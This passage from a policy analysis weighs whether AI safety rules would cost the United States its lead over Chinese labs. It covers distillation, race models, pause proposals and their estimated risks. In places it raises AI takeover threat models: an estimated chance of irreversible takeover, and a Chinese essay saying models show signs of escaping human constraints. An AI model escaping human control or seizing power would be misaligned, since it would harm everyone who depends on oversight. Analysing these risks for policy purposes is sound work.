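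Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. They openly described this and warned that too much distillation could stifle original research and leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

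An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American models. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side supplied a measurement of how much distillation contributed.

Two writers on AI expect that Chinese labs could cope without copying from American models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that answers from frontier models are an efficient way to start training a reasoning model, but argues that losing them would not greatly hamper Chinese labs. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs most, since large technology companies have plenty of their own data. Alibaba is one of those large companies,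 yet Anthropic found that it used Claude more than any other lab did, though it may have done so without depending on Claude.

The insiders' view fits the evidence better than the official's. Copying a model's outputs can't replace reinforcement learning, and the best-documented claims concern how much text the labs took, not how much their models improved. Losing access would probably delay Chinese labs most in fields where American models are far ahead. Lambert doubted that anyone could easily express the effect in months.

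### Papers, open weights and staff

Even a lab that never distils an American model benefits from American work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that many of the most notable advances came from companies with the most computing power. Its examples, all from Google and OpenAI, are Transformer-based language models, reasoning models, and scaling laws, which predict how models improve with size and data. Google published the Transformer design in 2017 and OpenAI published its scaling laws in 2020, so any lab could use them.

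Competitors can sometimes reproduce an advance just from knowing that a method works. OpenAI kept the details of its first reasoning model, o1, secret, but the model's release in September 2024 showed competitors that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length. DeepSeek released R1 four months later and published its method. DeepSeek said in its *Nature* article on R1 that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages it used to train its base model contained some. If this is true, R1 is an example of a spillover that checks on customers could not have stopped.

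American open weights used to matter a great deal. In November 2023 the Chinese start-up 01.AI topped a ranking of open models with a system that used some technology from Meta's Llama, according to The Straits Times' *China’s rush to dominate AI comes with a twist*. 01.AI's founder said the company had trained the model from scratch on its own data. At the time, industry insiders put China at least a year behind the United States.

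When OpenAI blocked access from China in July 2024, Chinese programmers mostly turned to Meta's models. Tobin reported in *China fuelling AI goals with state backing, open source, infra funding* that within a year they had strong alternatives from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so this spillover has become much smaller.

Staff also carry knowledge between countries. Lohn told Congress's commission on China that Beijing had lured some AI researchers with recruitment programmes and coerced others, and that American policies hostile to foreigners had helped Beijing do this. But most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, according to Epoch AI. One likely reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs.

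None of these accounts estimates how much each spillover contributes, but the lag between the two countries gives a rough idea of their combined speed. If Chinese labs match American models after three to eight months, they either obtain or independently discover most of the necessary knowledge within that time.

### What American developers take from China

Chinese labs have also developed methods that Americans use. In February 2024 DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a cheaper form of reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer *i* receives a reward rᵢ. The method then calculates how much better or worse that answer was than the others:

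Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with a positive score more likely and the rest less likely. A common earlier method trained a second model, often as large as the first, to judge progress. GRPO doesn't need a second model, which saves memory and computing power. Nvidia used GRPO in 2025 for its Llama-Nemotron models, which it also trained on R1's answers.

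The American lab Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling, according to *America's Open-Model Paradox* by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Sequoia points out that the lab could legally do this with Kimi but not with GPT or Claude. If Moonshot had distilled American models, some of what Inkling learned may have originally come from them.

These examples come from developers who publish their models. The leading closed labs rarely reveal which outside methods they use, so it is hard to know how much they use Chinese research. They can read it, and would lose a source of ideas if Chinese labs stopped publishing.

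### What American rules can do

Lohn told the commission that it was uncertain whether existing laws on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage prohibit unauthorized distillation. In April 2026, Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced a bill to punish it, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

The bill applies to a "model extraction attack", which means taking a closed American model's capabilities without authorisation to build or improve another model. The attacker must also have evaded access controls, used false credentials, or broken terms of service that forbid such use. Officials may infer the attacker's purpose from the volume, pattern and timing of the questions.

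Officials would have 180 days to identify the foreign companies responsible and would then publish a list of them. A committee would vote on adding later offenders to the Entity List. The President would also be allowed, but not required, to freeze an offender's American assets and prohibit Americans from dealing with it. Lohn thought the bill might be too weak to achieve the aim in its title.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill 43–0, according to The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. In June, Huizenga offered the text as an addition to a larger bill. That version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), gives the Commerce Department the leading role instead of the State Department.

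Under this definition, who faces sanctions could depend on a company's own terms of service. Google has found extraction attempts by companies and researchers from all over the world, according to PYMNTS's *Chinese AI Firms Could Face Penalties for Copying US Models*. The bill could therefore cover a French start-up as well as Moonshot, but not an American company that did the same. Johnson adds that American labs built their models largely on other people's work, often without consent or payment. Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics, for example, and Anthropic argues that its use was fair. That history makes it harder for Washington to persuade other governments to treat distillation as theft.

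Sanctions would do little direct harm to American labs, but they could hurt American companies that use Chinese models. The effect on Chinese labs would vary. Z.ai has been on the Entity List since January 2025, so listing it again would change nothing. A freeze on dealings with Americans would threaten Alibaba, which has shares listed in New York, much more than MiniMax, whose American sales covered only about 4% of its spending in the first nine months of 2025. Sanctions would at least depend on conduct that a lab can stop, unlike a ban on all Chinese models.

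Customer checks would also slow foreign labs more than American ones. The September advisory recommends stronger identity checks. The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bill introduced in October, would have the government develop voluntary standards against distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. Congress could make such checks compulsory, as the November chip rule did for data centres. Honest customers would face delays and American labs might lose some sales, but their researchers could keep working. Lambert thinks that distillation is almost impossible to stop completely while companies sell access to their models, and that limits on chip sales would have far more effect.

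Anthropic says antitrust rules make it harder for American labs to share information about distillation, and in June it asked Congress to make sharing easier. Sharing this information would cost the labs almost nothing. A lab can also withhold its best model from the public. Anthropic lets only approved organisations use Mythos 5 and has seen no attempts to distil it, but it gives up sales because of the restriction.

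Security duties address a more serious loss, the theft of a model's weights. A competitor that stole them would have the whole model without training it, and could study or modify it freely. Lohn wants specific federal security standards for large developers, and suggests that the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, might be able to impose them by directive, as another agency has done for pipelines and railways. Such standards would cost money and could slow American researchers somewhat if they restricted access to the weights. They would slow foreign labs only if those labs would otherwise have stolen a model.

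Limits on publishing research would address the spillovers that customer checks do not, but they would also slow American labs, which learn from one another's papers. Keeping foreign researchers in the United States avoids that drawback. Lohn recommends more welcoming visa policies, which would give American labs more staff and leave fewer experienced people for their competitors to hire.

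## A slowdown that binds only American labs

A testing rule, licence or pause that applied only to American labs would slow them more than foreign labs, whereas better security and stricter customer checks would not. How much the American lead would shrink depends on how long the measure delayed American labs and how much foreign progress comes from American work.

### What testing and reporting cost

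Scott Alexander gave a numerical estimate of the burden of light rules in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He meant duties like those in the California and New York laws, such as testing whether a model could hack infrastructure or help make biological weapons, and telling the government if it could.

METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that run similar tests, had yearly budgets of about $5 million and $15 million by his estimate, so he allowed $25 million for a large company. He expected GPT-6 to cost $25–75 billion to train, which would make the tests a thousandth of the cost or less. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would cost more than the tests themselves, and suggested 1% of training costs. He added perhaps another 1% for the demands he expected next, such as outside audits and checks on where chips are.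 If the United States has ten times China's compute and the rules add 2% to its costs, the advantage becomes

10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8

Alexander equated a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. If ability rises with the logarithm of compute, a 2% cost removes 0.9% of that lead, or three to six days.

His 1% is reasonable, though his figure for training cost looks too high. At DeepSeek's reported cost per operation, a run of 10²⁶ operations, larger than most of Anthropic's in 2026, would cost about $170 million, and $25 million would be 15% of that. But a lab also pays for experiments, failed runs and staff, so its whole AI budget is a fairer comparison. A company that only just reaches the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends $10 billion on AI over three years, and $25 million a year is 0.75% of that.

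The tenfold advantage is also larger than the four- or fivefold advantage implied by ChinaTalk's estimates once they include rented chips. The difference hardly matters here, because a 2% cost would only reduce a 4.5-fold advantage to 4.4. Alexander allowed that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and that ten such rules might accumulate. The tenfold advantage would then fall to 10 ÷ 1.1¹⁰, or about 3.9, which would be a serious loss. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act require much less than that.

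The estimate is weakest on delay, because a percentage of training costs doesn't show how long a lab has to wait, and even a rich company can't recover lost time by buying more chips. Suppose a lab trains a new generation of models every 26 weeks, and a licensing rule makes it stop work for four weeks each time while officials check the results. The lab would work at 26/30, or 87%, of its normal pace and lose about 1.6 months of progress a year. If its researchers could keep working during the check, as Chinese researchers can while the regulator considers a filing, the lab would lose almost no progress. The duties on Alexander's list mostly don't interrupt research, so his conclusion holds for them but not for every rule that sounds similar.

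He also argued that light rules might lengthen the lead. California's law makes large developers disclose how they protect unreleased weights, and location checks on chips would make smuggling harder. But a disclosure requirement is weaker than a security standard, so the California law's effect on the lead is probably small.

The accord that six American companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is even lighter. The companies promised internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. The economist Gan (2026) points out that the accord contains no penalties and no limit on the speed of development, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

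### How much of the lead a stricter rule would use

Some people want rules that slow research on purpose. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier, which asked Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then worked out what the United States could do alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes four options:

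- a temporary pause, during which companies would use all their compute to serve customers;
- a requirement to use at least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable;
- a ban on using any model less than about nine months old to help with AI research;
- a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, which outside assessors would estimate for each company.

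Under the second option, companies would have to publish their safety research. Auditors would not need to decide what counts as safety work, because a company has little reason to develop new capabilities if its competitors can read the results.

A simple calculation shows how much lead such rules could cost. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Measure progress in months of normal American work, and suppose that both countries advance at the same speed before the rule. The rule slows American labs to a fraction r of their normal pace. A share s of foreign progress is spillover and slows in the same proportion, so foreign labs advance at (1 − s) + s × r. Each month the lead shrinks by

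(1 − s) + s × r − r = (1 − s)(1 − r)

and over T months it falls by T(1 − s)(1 − r).

A rule that holds American labs to 80% of their normal pace for a year would cut a six-month lead to 3.6 months if foreign labs gain nothing from American work, and to 4.8 months if half their progress is spillover from it. A full pause would eliminate the lead after 6 months in the first case and 12 months in the second. The table repeats the calculation for the shortest and longest leads that researchers measured in 2026.

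| Lead at the start | After a year at 80% pace, s = 0 | After a year at 80% pace, s = 0.5 | Full pause uses it up, s = 0 | Full pause uses it up, s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.6 months | 1.8 months | After 3 months | After 6 months |
| 6 months | 3.6 months | 4.8 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
| 8 months | 5.6 months | 6.8 months | After 8 months | After 16 months |

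The AI Futures Project's 5% limit on capability research would slow labs much more than this. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) assumes that labs normally use half their compute for capability research and that four times as much compute doubles the pace. Cutting the share from 50% to 5% would then leave research at about 32% of its normal pace. Without spillover, a six-month lead would last less than nine months.

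The formula treats s as fixed, which makes it too optimistic about long slowdowns. Foreign labs can copy only what American labs have and they lack. As they catch up there is less left to copy, until they depend entirely on their own research. In Gan's model the follower absorbs a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, in addition to what it discovers itself. If research proceeds at a steady speed and the leader stops, the follower catches up after

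L × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

months, where L is the lead and u is the ratio of spillover to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If half of the follower's progress is spillover at first, u is 1, and a six-month lead lasts 8.3 months instead of 12.

The correction is smaller for a mild slowdown. After a year at 80% pace, the lead would be 4.5 months instead of 4.8. It would eventually settle at 3.6 months, because in this model the follower can't overtake a leader whose research is faster than the follower's own.

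The AI Futures Project estimated that if American labs stopped with a lead of four to eight months, China would need about a year to catch up. Working backwards from that estimate, Gan found that a six-month lead would last a year only if spillover from the leader supplied about 80% of the follower's progress at the start. Nobody has measured this share, but 80% seems high even with papers and open weights included, so China would probably catch up in less than a year if only American labs paused.

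### What race models add

The lead formula assumes that foreign labs go on working as before, but they might take more or fewer risks in response to an American rule. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition affects caution.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety q between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − q wins, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works with probability q and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

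Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. Lowering q slightly raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth q × e. But the lower safety also hurts in the 1/n of cases that the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

q = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

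The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge increases the danger because a team that knows the race is close has a reason to skimp on safety. When every team knows all the capabilities, only the gap Δ between the best two teams matters. If the leader chooses safety q, the second team can win by choosing just under q − Δ. Winning that way is worth about q − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth q(1 − e), so it holds back if q is no higher than Δ/e. The leader chooses exactly that level, so a larger lead lets it be more careful.

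#### A safety minimum for the leader alone

Armstrong and colleagues did not consider a rule that binds only one team, but their assumptions can be used to work out its effect when two teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader's government requires a safety level of at least m. If m is below Δ/e, nothing changes, because the leader is already that careful. If m is higher, the second team gains by being less careful than the leader, and it wins with a safety level just under m − Δ.

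If the same minimum binds both teams, the second team can't go below m. The leader can then choose any level up to m + Δ and still win. With a gap of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the results are:

| Rule | Winner | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.3 | 70% |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the leader only | Second team | 0.2 | 80% |
| Minimum of 0.9 for the leader only | Second team | 0.6 | 40% |
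| Minimum of 0.5 for both teams | Leader | 0.8 | 20% |

If a moderate rule binds only the leader, the other team wins the race, and disaster becomes more likely because that team is less careful than the leader would have been. A very strict rule for the leader reduces the chance of disaster, because the second team can win without taking such large risks, but the leader's country still loses the race. Extending the moderate rule to both teams works much better than tightening it for the leader alone.

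These results depend on each team choosing its level of safety once, at the start. The model leaves out the possibility that Washington could relax its rule if Chinese labs came close. It also leaves out spillover from the leader's work to the second team, which has less to work with when the leader slows down.

#### A model in which the teams can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any time. Knowledge of how to make AI safe advances steadily, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. Of the two strategies the paper compares, racing and restraint, only racing is stable when the danger is low, both are stable at intermediate levels, and only restraint is stable when the danger is high. Under restraint, a firm that is behind keeps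 racing until it catches up, while the leader may stop and wait for safety research.

This revises the 2013 result in two ways. A leader may stop out of self-interest, without any agreement, if it believes the danger is great enough. Secrecy also becomes harmful, because a firm that can hide new capabilities until it releases them can build a larger lead before the other responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain. Teams in this model can use information to check that the other side is holding back, whereas in the older model they could use it only to decide how many corners to cut. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

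An experiment with human players offers a little evidence on which kind of model is more realistic. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices depended partly on their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. These results give some support to the idea that restraint encourages restraint, but they also suggest that American leaders would find it hard to keep a strict rule once their own labs had fallen behind.

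### Whether to spend the lead

The case against any slowdown is that second place may be worth very little. Trump said "whoever wins super intelligence wins" when he signed the September accord. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead because the Chinese Communist Party could use frontier AI to entrench authoritarian rule. The argument becomes stronger once AI does most AI research. In Gan's scenario, progress from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses human experts in every field takes 18 months at full speed, and half of it happens in the last three months. A three-month lead at the end would therefore equal half of the total progress.

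*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) identifies three assumptions behind this position: that extra speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules delay labs enough to matter, and that the security gained by arriving first outweighs the dangers of hurrying. A lasting lead looks doubtful while Chinese labs match American models within three to eight months. Reporting duties don't delay labs enough to matter, but a pause would. Most of the disagreement about strict rules is therefore over the third assumption, which depends on how dangerous rushed development would be.

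The AI Futures Project thinks racing at full speed would be extremely dangerous. As an example, it supposes that a full-speed race carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that a system of risk limits could reduce this to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead. On this view, American labs can use their lead to do safety research, and Washington can let them speed up again if China gets too close. The group adds that American labs can't yet protect their models from theft by foreign governments. If China could steal a superhuman model soon after an American lab built it, racing would produce little lead, and slowing down while improving security might produce a larger one.

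The 75% and 40% are judgements that nobody can check, and people who think the risk is 5% will reach a different conclusion. The plan also requires officials to know how far behind Chinese labs are, which would be difficult if Beijing kept its best models inside China. Officials would have to relax the rule before China caught up, but not as soon as companies complained.

There is also a dispute about when to slow down. The AI Futures Project prefers limits on risk because these slow development most at the end, when the systems are most dangerous and can themselves help with safety research. Gan finds that this timing could backfire if China keeps racing, because Chinese labs would draw level just as both countries' systems became most dangerous. He tested three of the proposals on the same scenario:

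| American rule while China races | Chance of catastrophe from either country |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Limit on monthly risk | 97% |
| Ban on using recent models for AI research | 87% |
| 5% of compute for capabilities, 25% for safety | 41% |

The first two rules reduce the danger from American labs considered alone, from 75% to 65% under the first and 68% under the second, but both increase the total danger. These figures are based on the assumptions that Chinese labs learn about safety half as fast as American labs normally do, and that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by stopping the other. Other assumptions could change the ranking, but this example shows that a rule can increase the total danger even if it makes American labs safer.

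Others deny that China is in the same race. Chan, of Brookings, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve manufacturing, health care and government services, and that artificial general intelligence is not their goal. Alexander similarly describes a Chinese strategy of staying a year or two behind in models and getting ahead in robots, drones and factories. If this is right, slower progress at the frontier would hurt the United States little in the contest Beijing cares about, and rules that discourage American hospitals and factories from using AI could hurt it more. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, go further and argue that the race isn't worth running.

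This position describes the Chinese government better than every Chinese lab. Alexander himself makes an exception for DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, who takes superintelligence seriously. Beijing could also stop being content to follow, particularly if Chinese labs drew level with American ones and it had a chance to lead.

### Whether labs would leave

A strict American rule might drive labs abroad, where they could continue at full speed. The United States would then lose its lead and its control over the technology. Stein-Perlman left open in 2023 whether this would happen, but events since then make the question easier to answer.

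A lab that moved abroad would need computing capacity to train its models, but countries other than the United States and China have only about a tenth of the world's AI computing capacity, and much of that is already in use. Building more would take years and require chips that the US government could refuse to license for a company that had left to avoid its rules. The government could also write the rule to cover any company with American headquarters or owners, so that training in a Canadian data centre would not exempt the company.

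Existing contracts also make it harder for labs to move abroad. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic alone made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments run for years. A lab that did move would still want American customers, so a market-access rule could apply to it abroad.

Researchers can move much more easily than data centres. Many at the leading American labs were born abroad, and a long pause would give the most ambitious a reason to take jobs in London, Abu Dhabi or Beijing. Investors could also put new money into foreign start-ups. Both changes would speed up foreign labs' research, so the lead would shrink faster than the formula predicts. This is a serious objection to a pause of several years, but a weak one to a testing rule that adds 1% to costs, since moving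 would cost a lab far more than complying.

### Whether other governments would follow

If China adopted similar limits of its own, the lead would stop shrinking. The AI Futures Project considers this possible because Beijing also wants AI to develop safely. There were some signs of this in November 2026, when China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. Such standards could cover training, whereas China's current tests mostly concern the output that models give the public.

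The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay says frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and warns that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

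Both developments suggest that Beijing has its own reasons to worry, since the United States had no binding federal rule on frontier AI for China to copy. But an essay doesn't commit the government to anything, and a government that believes in an intelligence explosion might decide to try to reach it before other countries do. Diplomacy was less encouraging. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, found the two countries moving further apart on AI governance.

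Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The Prime Minister's Office set out the plan on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. Many countries could sign the compact, including China, which belongs to the G20. Much of it resembles the FRONTIER Act, so an American law could give it a tested model. But the proposal does not limit the speed of development. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, which leaves open who would enforce them.

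It is harder to say whether American restraint would bring an agreement closer. Alexander thinks visible American caution would strengthen the Chinese officials who want more caution at home. Experience with domestic rules would also give the United States auditors and methods that a treaty could use. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that the purpose of restraint is to benefit the United States, so it is not a concession to adversaries.

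If the United States slows down first, it has less to offer in negotiations, because China could benefit from the slowdown without promising anything. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* therefore recommends extending the American lead, both to gain time for managing risks and to increase American leverage in talks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supports slowing frontier AI development, but he thinks that the stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely and that the need to stay ahead of China limits what democracies can do on their own.

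A conditional rule would avoid some of this difficulty. The AI Futures Project suggests that Washington tighten its limits if China adopts similar ones and relax them if China accelerates. The Institute for Progress proposes that companies move resources away from automated AI research only if that research crosses a defined risk threshold. Either version would let Washington keep most of its lead until it had a reason to give it up. The first would also give Beijing an incentive to join, provided that each side could see what the other was doing.

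The size of the lead would still matter after an agreement. In Gan's model of a joint pause, both countries stop improving their models but keep acquiring chips, so a country that cheated would progress faster the longer the pause had lasted. A follower that needed 12 months to catch up at the start would need 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months at the start, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An American slowdown that used up most of the lead before talks began could therefore make an agreement harder to verify and easier to break.
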